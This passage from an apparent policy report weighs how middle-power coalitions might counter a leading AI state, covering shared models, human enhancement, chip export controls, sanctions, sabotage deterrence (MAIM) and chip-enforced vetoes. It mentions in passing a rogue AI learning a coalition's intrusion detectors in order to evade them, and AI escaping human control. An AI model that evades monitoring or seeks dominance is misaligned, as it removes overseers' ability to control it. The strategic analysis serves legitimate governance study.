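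A jointly built model would keep a coalition's economy and government running if the leader cut off access to its AI, and it could do much of the routine work of defending networks. It would be a poor defence against a far more capable AI. Specialised industries would give the members something to bargain with, even though their AI is weaker.

### Sharing without helping the leader

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht doubted that the United States would accept a project that matched its best models four months later and released the results to everyone, including terrorists. American companies would also have only four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it. The more useful such a project was to countries without their own AI, the more reason the leading country would have to stop it.

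Keeping the work within a consortium reduces this problem, but methods and models can still leak from its members. Leicht calls hiring researchers from leading companies a more or less legal form of industrial espionage, because they bring their former employers' methods with them. He wants the consortium to learn from the leader in this way, but the leader can hire the consortium's researchers too. Federated learning protects each member's data but not the model, because every centre that helps with the training normally holds a copy and a thief needs to break into only one.

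Each additional member makes a leak more likely. Suppose every member has an independent 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year. A group of seven, the number of states behind the new European lab, would have a 30% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 19 would have a 62% chance. The 5% is an assumption, but the risk would grow with membership even if the true figure were different. A consortium still needs many members to afford the project.

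The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. A leader that is well ahead would learn little from a follower's ordinary training methods, so members can share these fairly freely. Defensive work needs more protection. If the leader or a rogue AI finds out how the coalition detects intruders, or which flaws it has discovered in the leader's systems, it can avoid the detectors and repair the flaws. This supports the secrecy Bengio wants, but the labs he proposes must also share their defences widely enough for the others to cope if one fails. The coalition could give every member the finished defensive software and let only a few specialists see how it works. The other members would then have to trust software they can't inspect, which is one of their objections to relying on the leader's AI.

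## Human enhancement as a way to keep pace

A coalition could pool all its chips and models and still lose control of events if none of its people can follow what the AI systems are doing. Hendrycks struggled to say what people would contribute to his AI Leviathan. One answer is to make people more capable. Turchin and colleagues name Elon Musk as the best-known supporter of this idea. He wanted AI teams to work together openly and humans to upgrade themselves to avoid becoming obsolete.

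In the closest kind of merger, an AI grows around a human core through implants and added software. Turchin and colleagues see an advantage in having only one agent, since there is no separate AI whose goals might conflict with the person's. But the outcome then depends on that person's ethics. Less drastic methods, one of them already widely used, keep people and machines separate.

### Working with AI tools

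An AI system can draft, forecast or recommend, and a person can then accept, correct or reject the result. Researchers call this augmentation when the person does better with the AI than without it, and synergy when the pair also does better than the AI alone. Augmentation is enough to make a coalition's staff more productive, but people remain necessary to the work only if there is synergy.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out how much the result depended on which was stronger. The pair scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than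 the AI alone when the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to the 2024 study, includes more recent systems and finds the same pattern. Across 1,955 results, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the person and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat one without it about 65% of the time, but the pair would beat the better of the two alone only about 40% of the time. Results varied widely between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

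*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how people lower an AI's performance by rejecting correct advice because they don't understand it, interfering with tasks the AI already does better, or losing attention after a long run of correct answers. They may also fail to step in when the AI meets an unfamiliar case, which is when they could help most.

A person and an AI system can still do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional algorithm recommended how much stock to order, a language model adjusted the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. The three together scored 0.534. With either the person or the language model removed, the better score was 0.484, so the full combination gained about 10%, averaged over three test cases.

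AI tools have the great advantage of being available to a coalition now, but the leader's staff can use them too, and with better models. As AI improves, there will also be fewer tasks where people add anything. Even where people no longer improve performance, a coalition may still want them to approve important actions, because these experiments measured performance and not whether anyone could stop an AI from doing harm. Requiring approval would then lower the coalition's performance, which would put it at a disadvantage against a less careful rival.

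### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records signals from neurons and translates them into commands, text or speech. Some devices also send signals into the brain. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, lists uses such as relieving Parkinson's disease, controlling robot arms and helping almost completely paralysed people communicate. In 2023, an implant allowed a woman who had lost her speech to the disease ALS to communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. This greatly benefits such patients, but a healthy person would gain nothing from communicating more slowly than they can already speak.

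Bostrom doubts that brain-computer interfaces will lead to superintelligence. Surgery carries serious health risks, and eyes, ears and hands are already good at moving information in and out of the brain. A faster connection also wouldn't make the brain think faster. If a researcher spends a fifth of the working day reading and typing and the rest thinking, an interface that eliminated the reading and typing would let the researcher do at most 25% more work.

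Turchin and colleagues also describe a network of people connected through neural interfaces, which might become more intelligent than any of its members. But brains don't store ideas in a common format, so Bostrom expects that thoughts couldn't be copied directly from one brain to another and that members would still have to put them into words or some other shared code. The medical results so far don't establish when useful enhancement of healthy people will be possible.

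### Selecting and editing embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and usually implant one of the resulting embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Parents who want a more intelligent child can then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

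Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in a 2014 paper how much embryo selection could raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed that the IQs of a couple's possible children have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Choosing the best of 100 would add about 19. In the abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), they predict that embryo selection alone would have a significant but probably not drastic effect on society over 50 years.

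The estimate of 11.5 points assumes that parents can identify the best embryo without error. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a real score, which explained only 4.3% of the variation in IQ. They paired the genomes of adults at random, simulated ten embryos for each couple, and found an average gain of about 3 points. With five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5. They also derived an approximate formula:

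gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × r × √(ln n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait (15 points for IQ), r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and n is the number of embryos. Better scores help much more than additional embryos. A score that explained four times as much of the variation would double r and raise the gain to about 6 points. Going from ten embryos to 1,000 would multiply the gain by only 1.7.

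The estimates differ mostly because they assume different levels of accuracy for the score. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the ceiling at 9 points, assuming a score could use all the common variants that affect intelligence. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at about 6, because it counts only genetic effects that studies can detect between siblings. These are the effects that matter, since parents are choosing among siblings.

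Companies have begun to sell embryo selection for IQ. In *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Scott Alexander, who declares conflicts of interest, reports that one of them, Herasight, claims a gain of 6 to 9 points.

| Estimate | Embryos | What the score can predict | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10 | All genetic differences | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 10 | All common variants | 9 |
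| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 10 | Everything detectable between siblings | 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 10 | What a 2019 score could predict | 3 |
| Herasight, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* | 5 | What the company's own score can predict | 6 |

Herasight's figure for five embryos equals the sceptical ceiling for ten, so the two can't both be right. Part of the gap probably comes from measurement, because large genetic studies often use intelligence tests that take only a few minutes, and correcting for their errors raises the estimates. Nobody has checked any of these numbers in a grown child. *Foretelling the Future* calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the evidence comes from modelling. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) wants policymakers to consider banning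 it, though perhaps allowing cautious use later against serious diseases.

Individual results would vary widely. In an example from Karavani and colleagues, selection raises a child's expected IQ from 100 to 106, but the likely range is still 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average.

Much larger gains would require repeating the selection. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and start again. Shulman and Bostrom thought each generation might take six months or less. According to the EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, but scientists can't yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. The children would be less closely related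 to the people raising them, and the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

Editing an embryo's DNA would avoid some of this. Scientists have edited human embryos that grew into children, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. An editor would first need to know which variants cause differences in intelligence rather than merely correlate with them, and would then have to change a great many of them safely.

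All these methods require waiting for a child to grow up. A child conceived at the beginning of 2027 will turn 18 in late 2045 and might finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s.

### Brain emulation

Brain emulation would copy a person's mind into software. In the usual proposal, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and scan them with microscopes. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons and simulates it using models of how each type of neuron behaves. If this worked, a coalition could make thousands of copies of its best researcher and run each one faster than a living brain.

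Turchin and colleagues thought in 2019 that emulating a human brain was far off, if it was possible at all. In 2024, scientists completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly each connection works or how it changes with learning. Optimists expect a full scan of a human brain in the mid-2030s and a working emulation a few years later, mainly because they expect AI to do much of the work. An emulation that depends on AI that capable would probably arrive too late to compete with it.

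The advantages of emulation over other AI are also uncertain. *Superintelligence 27*, another guide to Bostrom's book, lists the hope that emulations would inherit human values. Copying values may require a more exact scan than copying useful skills, so a crude emulation could be an excellent engineer without sharing the original person's conscience. Human nature may also not be a good model, and engineers could learn enough from emulation research to build brain-like AI before anyone can copy a whole person.

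### Whether any of this could arrive in time

| Method | Best result so far | Earliest date it could help a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Working with AI | Large gains over people alone, average losses against the better of person or AI | Now |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Partial recovery of speech and movement in patients | Unknown for healthy people |
| Embryo selection | Predicted gains of about 2.5 to 6 IQ points from five embryos | Mid-2040s |
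| Iterated selection or heavy editing | No children yet | Around 2050, if the methods worked soon |
| Brain emulation | Complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain | Late 2030s, on optimistic forecasts |

Embryo selection is slow, and its gains are small. A child conceived today will take nearly 20 years to grow up, whereas ChatGPT appeared only four years ago. American and Chinese models are about seven months apart, so a 20-year delay is more than 30 times the gap that already worries a coalition. A gain of six IQ points is less than the average difference of eight points between two tests that the same person takes 30 days apart, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*.

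Biological enhancement is useful only if AI progress slows, either because governments agree to slow it or because it runs into technical limits. For embryo selection, the slowdown would have to last about two decades. Even then, enhanced people would not match a superintelligence, but they might use the time to work out how to control one, a more modest and perhaps more useful goal.

A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion made a similar case for extreme enhancement, arguing that it could produce people able to solve the problem of dangerous AI if humanity survives until they grow up. There wouldn't have to be many of them, and a small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. In a group of 100,000 people with an average IQ of 100, about 135 score above 145. If the average rises to 106 and the spread stays the same, about 470 do. If it rises to 111.5,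 nearly 1,300 do.

This is the best argument for embryo selection as a long-term investment, and many governments could afford it. Alexander puts IVF in the United States at about $15,000 and one company's screening of five embryos at $3,250, so 100,000 births would cost around $1.8 billion. But another participant in the same discussion objected that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas. Some of the extra researchers would surely work for the leading developer or speed up AI development themselves.

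### Enhanced people as a new leader

Enhancement improves a coalition's position only if its members gain more than the leader does, and a rich leader can buy the same IVF and implants. Access and benefits would also be unequal within a society. Only 2–3% of American babies are born through IVF, and polygenic scores work best for people of European descent, who provided most of the data. According to Herasight's figures, choosing among five embryos can reduce the risk of diabetes by 47% for a European family but by only 29% for an African one.

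The more powerful methods could create a dominant actor. The first group to emulate a brain could make as many copies as its computers allowed, and Bostrom expects such a group to extend its lead. It might then develop more advanced AI with little interference. Turchin and colleagues include among their possible safety solutions a single uploaded person who prevents all other superintelligences from emerging, but everyone else would then face the kind of dominant actor that a coalition is meant to prevent.

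### The second transition

Even if a coalition builds a powerful system that includes people, a more powerful AI that no longer needs them could appear later. Bostrom calls this the "second transition." The results on working with AI show why it could happen without any rebellion. Once an AI performs better alone than with a person, every owner has a reason to remove the person, and the owners who do so gain on those who don't.

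Developing brain emulations first might make the later transition to AI less dangerous. Emulations would already be numerous and fast when the new AI arrived, so it would have less room to pull ahead. They would also be closer to it in ability than ordinary people are, which should make it easier to control. *Superintelligence 27* still calls the overall effect on risk unclear, because humanity would have to survive two transitions instead of one.

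Developing emulations before advanced AI could raise or lower the total risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that going straight to advanced AI carries a 40% risk of disaster, and that developing emulations first carries a 15% risk of its own. If the later move to AI then carries a 25% risk, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.75, or about 36%, which is slightly safer than going straight to AI. If the later risk is 30%, the total is 40.5%, which is slightly worse. Emulation therefore has to make the later transition considerably safer to justify its own risk.

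Turchin and colleagues conclude that any system with humans inside it would need AI police to prevent a second transition. The police would face the same pressure, since a force that waits for human approval is slower than a rogue AI that doesn't. A coalition that wants people to keep a real part in decisions would therefore have to require this of its own members and persuade or compel the leader to accept the same rule.

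## Trade restrictions, sanctions and sabotage against the leader

A coalition that can't match the leader's AI can still try to slow the leader down. The mildest way is to stop selling it what it needs, and the most dangerous is to attack the data centers where it trains its models. All of these measures work better early, because a leader that thinks it is close to victory will accept losses that would have stopped it a few years before.

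### The chip supply chain

Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold, since a handful of companies control their production. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, names the main ones:

| Step | Who controls it | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chips | Mostly Nvidia | United States |
| Building the lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML alone | Netherlands |
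| Making the processors | TSMC, almost alone, in a couple of plants | Taiwan |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and United States |

An American leader would have the chip designs and some of the memory, but it would depend on others for lithography machines and most processors. A Chinese leader would be weak at every step of the supply chain. China is trying to reproduce every step, but MIRI describes its progress as slow.

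Estimates of how long a leader would need to replace these suppliers are vague. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says only that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A seven-month delay would roughly erase an American leader's current lead over China, while a delay of several years could let others overtake it. Huawei's small output after years of effort suggests that a country that has to build the whole supply chain would need years rather than months.

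A leader cut off from new chips would keep the ones it already has. If worldwide production kept growing at its recent pace and none of it went to the United States, the American share of AI compute would fall from 72% to about 29% within a year. But most production uses American designs, and if the cut-off stopped production everywhere, the American share would stay at 72%.

Cutting off the leader's supply of new chips would at least slow its progress. By rough estimates, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and better training methods triple what each chip can achieve. Together, these increase effective computing power 13.5-fold a year, or almost four doublings. Without new chips, and with research continuing at the same pace, the leader would manage about one and a half doublings a year. It could make up some of the difference by moving chips from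 serving customers to training. A leader that expects to win within a year may therefore have all the chips it needs.

Companies and countries that cut off the leader would also hurt themselves. Chipmakers would lose their largest customers, and most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Taiwan also relies on the possibility of American military help to deter a Chinese invasion. A leader could weaken any coalition by threatening each supplier separately.

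Chatham House recommends that middle powers with strong industries try to dominate one segment of the AI supply chain to gain leverage. But *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic weight if large parts of their economies are automated by companies based in the superpowers. A country whose hospitals and banks run on the leader's AI can't easily threaten to withhold supplies from the leader.

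### An agreement among middle powers

A draft agreement published in 2025 would organise middle powers to apply this kind of pressure together. Its drafters think that a middle power can neither win an AI race nor stop a superpower alone. It may be left with what they call a "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies with a superpower and hopes that its sovereignty will be respected once the superpower gains a decisive strategic advantage. The ally would still lose if the superpower lost control of its AI. The agreement therefore aims to stop everyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence, and it can begin without the superpowers' consent.

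The agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of the world's population. Until then, members don't have to impose costly measures, so a country can sign early without confronting the superpowers alone. Rich countries would find the population condition harder to meet. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Canada produce more than a quarter of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. The European Union and India together would just meet both conditions, and would include the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

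Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation as precedents. It also includes red lines for AI research, with a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties escalate from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty at the same time. An outsider would know what to expect, and its retaliation would fall on the whole group instead of the country that acted first.

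In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence by arguing that the most dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The United Nations Charter recognises this right "if an armed attack occurs", and governments already disagree about whether it covers attacks that haven't started. Extending it to cover research would go much further. The drafters accept that their measures depart from established custom, but justify them by the danger of a permanent lead in automated AI research.

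A group with a fifth of world output can't force a superpower to do much. Each new member is meant to make it more expensive to stay outside. Eventually, one superpower might gain more by joining and isolating the other than by continuing to race. But if few others join, the first members will have given up trade and achieved little.

Sanctions also deter the leader less as it gets closer to its goal. Suppose they reduce its annual output by 5%. If it expects to win in five years, it can expect to lose 25% of a year's output before then. If it expects to win in six months, that falls to 2.5%, and it may think that victory will let it end the sanctions.

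The drafters acknowledge that even complete economic isolation may fail once superpowers believe superintelligence is within reach, and that members may then need more extreme measures. One of them has argued that sanctions could still slow the superpowers' programmes enough for middle powers to prepare a military deterrent. Preparing one would turn a trade agreement into a military alliance at the most dangerous moment, and few of its likely members have the forces to threaten a superpower.

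### Enforcing a halt without every country

MIRI's governance team argues that a halt doesn't need universal membership if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and requiring approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

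Members would deny countries outside the agreement advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power. Members' citizens and companies could not fund, teach or otherwise support banned research anywhere in the world. Since chips wear out and become obsolete, MIRI expects outsiders' supplies to shrink. Controlling cloud access would be especially useful against a company or a rogue AI that relied on rented computers.

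Countries that joined the agreement would get access to supervised computing clusters, and poorer ones would get help with the costs of monitoring. Any actor that moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyber operations, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware. Former members would face the same measures, and a country that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large computing clusters. MIRI's *Summary* presents the agreement as a way to avoid war, because states that understood the danger might otherwise attack one another's projects.

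The plan would work best if both the United States and China were members. MIRI thinks that if they and their close allies joined, no outside country could realistically make the best AI chips. But the leading powers would then be using the plan to stop everyone else from overtaking them. A coalition trying to stop the United States would lack most of the world's chips and chip designers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making others do the same, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

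Even if both powers joined the agreement, a member could still make a late attempt to build superintelligence. MIRI accepts that a state might break the rules if it thought it could succeed before anyone could stop it. The other members would probably try to sabotage its project. If they doubted that sabotage would work, they might also leave the agreement and join the race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

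In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect states to threaten sabotage even without a treaty. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals have a reason to disable a state's superintelligence project because it would threaten their survival whether that state kept sole control of the system or lost control of it. If every state knows this, none should dare to try for dominance.

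The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear power can retaliate even after an attack, but with MAIM, rivals act before the leader's project succeeds. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the threat of sabotage can deter even if the leader wouldn't know who had carried it out. A rival can make the threat without equally good AI, so Russia, for example, could use it despite having little hope of competing in AI.

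The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and Khoja's term for AI systems carrying out AI research without people. They want states to set out a series of escalating responses, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild responses would give the leader chances to back down. They also want states to discuss red lines, accept inspections and avoid fortifying their data centres.

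One objection is that the leader may lose nothing by trying for dominance. A RAND group led by Iskander Rehman points out that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having rivals destroy it. Suppose that dominance is worth V to the leader, that it loses L in addition to the project if the attempt fails, and that sabotage succeeds with probability q. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − q)V > qL. If L is zero, the leader should try unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If V is nine times L, rivals need more than a 90% chance of stopping the leader to deter it.

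Rivals can raise L by threatening to punish the leader as well as to make its project fail. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that this is much more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation than threatening the project alone. It also argues that the prize of world dominance is so large that mere delay won't deter a determined state.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a leader that kept going. Rivals could tie the severest responses to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and so push the leader towards safer ones. The leader would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it refused inspections and fortified its sites despite repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn more about its intentions. Even with these benefits, the leader could still win a slower and more expensive race.

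### Knowing when to act

Rivals can't time their threats well if they don't know how far the leader has got. Counting chips and data centres isn't enough, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), because new algorithms may matter just as much. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to report, and spies would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying can also raise tensions, because information that reveals a rival's progress can help someone copy it.

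Misjudging whether a rival is building superintelligence could be disastrous. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. Or it might fail to notice a rival using a new method and never act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

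Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. They say that, under most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond, and inspections would help them respond accurately. MIRI had already objected that this reasoning is circular, because states need a believable threat to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A coalition might avoid this problem by offering the leader something in exchange for inspections while the leader still needed the coalition's factories or markets.

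It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line. AI, by contrast, takes over research gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building AI. A leader could keep taking steps that are each too small to start a war over.

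Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested exactly where that line is. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly notes that Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility still makes it more cautious. But everyone would recognise the act in both examples as hostile. AI research also produces medicines and profits, so a leader can plausibly deny that any one step is a bid for dominance.

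MIRI would set the red lines much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train leading models, because outsiders can observe these steps more easily than an AI's abilities. The leader would also still be some way from victory, so it would have less to gain by defying the coalition. But these red lines would stop or delay useful AI along with dangerous AI.

### Sabotage against a prepared leader

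Sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI developers track their training closely and can go back to an earlier version of a model. In war games about a superintelligence race, players for the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides have continued more slowly, though MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample. If both sides lose six months, a seven-month lead stays the same.

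The leader could also hide its computers, spread them over many sites or put them underground. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* asks whether states could agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines, which would keep projects visible and within reach of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such protection to take a lot of time and money, and Delaney thinks the delay might let China catch up. But a leader could prepare years in advance, before anyone had a good reason to attack.

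Some American strategists recommend protecting AI infrastructure against attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure while promising not to attack China's. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so that neither side faces sudden and complete defeat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making AI infrastructure more resilient over restricting progress. *AI Security Priorities (2026)* adds that the United States should commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals or sabotages American AI.

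This approach could make war less likely without giving anyone control of the world if progress stays gradual. But if one country can pull far ahead, the approach would protect that country from the only measure that could stop it quickly. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining is weak evidence against Mazarr's assumption that progress will be gradual.

### The risk of war

Delaney estimates the chances that MAIM would work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival that threatens it. He thinks there is:

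- a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone;
- a 60% chance that China will then attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months;
- a 60% chance that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate fiercely. A coalition of middle powers would probably do worse. If its chance of imposing such a delay were 20%, the total would fall to about 8%.

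The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear-armed states may have less reason to attack than MAIM assumes. He doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably destroy another power's nuclear weapons or stop all of them in flight. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its control systems off outside networks, while an attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could survive a rival's large lead in AI, though countries without nuclear weapons would be more exposed.

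Governments may not believe him, however. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, even if they are wrong. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail might still attack. The leader might also start the war itself. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, covers wars that states fight to secure the advantages of advanced AI as well as wars to deny them to a rival.

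Hendrycks and Khoja see the attempt to gain dominance as the real aggression, and sabotage as proportionate self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but unless the leader's government also accepted the new norms, it would treat an attack on its data centres like any other attack on its territory.

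Sabotage takes effect faster than sanctions, so it could still work when the leader is close to winning. But it may be possible only for a short period. Before then, rivals lack the evidence to justify an attack, and afterwards, as Mazarr points out, the leader's superintelligence could prevent one. He also doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney expects that China will probably have time to notice and respond if AI takes months or years to go from automating research to superintelligence. A leader that knew this would have a reason to hurry and to neglect safety.

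### Deterrence by several states

A 2026 proposal would divide the power to stop a dangerous project among several sovereign states. They would set up an international organisation to supervise a few sites holding most of the world's advanced computing power. The organisation would develop safe AI there and share it with members. It could punish violations by restricting access first to its best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power.

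Member states would also keep the power to act without the organisation. About 30% of them, or perhaps a larger share, could vote to switch off a computing site. As a last resort, a state with the means could destroy one. The sites would be in remote areas to limit casualties. These powers are meant to stop a group of members from protecting a dangerous project and the organisation from becoming the dominant actor itself.

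Under the proposal, France, Britain and other European states would begin by forming a coalition open to all. They would strengthen the French and British nuclear forces against new kinds of attack and warn everyone, including allies, that developing advanced AI outside a cooperative framework would eventually bring a response. They would leave the exact threshold vague and increase the pressure gradually, using military strikes only if milder measures failed. According to the proposal, France probably wouldn't apply this policy until AI was doing a substantial share of AI research, and the approach might not do more good than harm.

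Spreading the threat across several states makes it harder to remove, because the leader would have to disable or buy off all of them instead of just one. It also gives more governments a chance to make a terrible mistake. Suppose five states watch the leader, and each has a 10% chance per year of acting on a false alarm and a 50% chance of acting against a real bid for dominance.

| Who can trigger a response | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of a response to a real bid |
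|---|---|---|
| One state, with no others watching | 10% | 50% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 97% |
| Any two of the five together | 8% | 81% |

With five members, a 30% voting rule would require two votes. In this invented example, the rule is better on both counts than relying on a single state. But the proposal also lets a state act alone in using force, which would bring back the 41% risk, at least among states able to use force. The figures also assume that the five states err independently. If they all rely on the same intelligence, or the leader deceives them all in the same way, a second vote would add little protection.

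Switching off a site also requires that the organisation already supervise the leader's computers. Europe's warnings are supposed to persuade the leader to accept this supervision, but a leader that expects to win soon could refuse and dare the Europeans to carry out their threats. France could then have to choose between attacking a nuclear-armed state and showing that it would not act on its warnings.

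## Guaranteed access and mutual vetoes agreed with the leader

A leader that would resist sanctions or sabotage may still accept a deal. Other countries could ask for a share of the leader's AI or for the power to switch it off. Neither concession is worth much if the leader can withdraw it after it stops needing those countries, so most proposals try to make the deal hard to undo.

### Chips that enforce a deal

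Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that handles everything going in or out. It could certify facts about the chip's work, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing power to train, without revealing anything else. It could also block work that breaks agreed rules. If someone forced the enclosure open, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

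Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe seven "balance of power guarantees", which would stop one state from getting too far ahead. Two of these are shared access to the leading models and a mutual veto. Four others would limit what goes into training, total computing power, what models can do, and the size of armed forces. The last would move all frontier development into one international project.

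To share a model, the leader would encrypt it so that only particular chips in another country could run it. That country could use the model in private, and the leader couldn't withdraw it. The leader would know that nobody could copy the model or remove its safeguards. But the guarantee covers only models the leader has already handed over. Forcing the leader to share each new model before using it would probably require a trusted third party. Aarne and Petrie therefore think states would more likely rely on other kinds of pressure, and might pay a market price for access.

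Under a mutual veto, chips would run only with a current operating licence, a digital permit that governments sign with secret keys. The number of signatures a chip needs determines who has power over it.

| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | The recipient's chips | The recipient can run the model but not copy it, and the leader can't take it back |
| Licence that every bloc must sign | Each bloc | Any bloc can switch off the others' chips |
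| Licence that any one major state can sign | Each major state | A chip stops only if all of them refuse |
| Change to the chips' rules | All or most members | No state can rewrite the rules alone |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the single-signature licence as a protection against abuse. But it would not give a lagging state a veto, because the leader could license its own chips. To give its rivals a real veto, the leader would have to let them switch off much of its AI.

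### What a veto is worth

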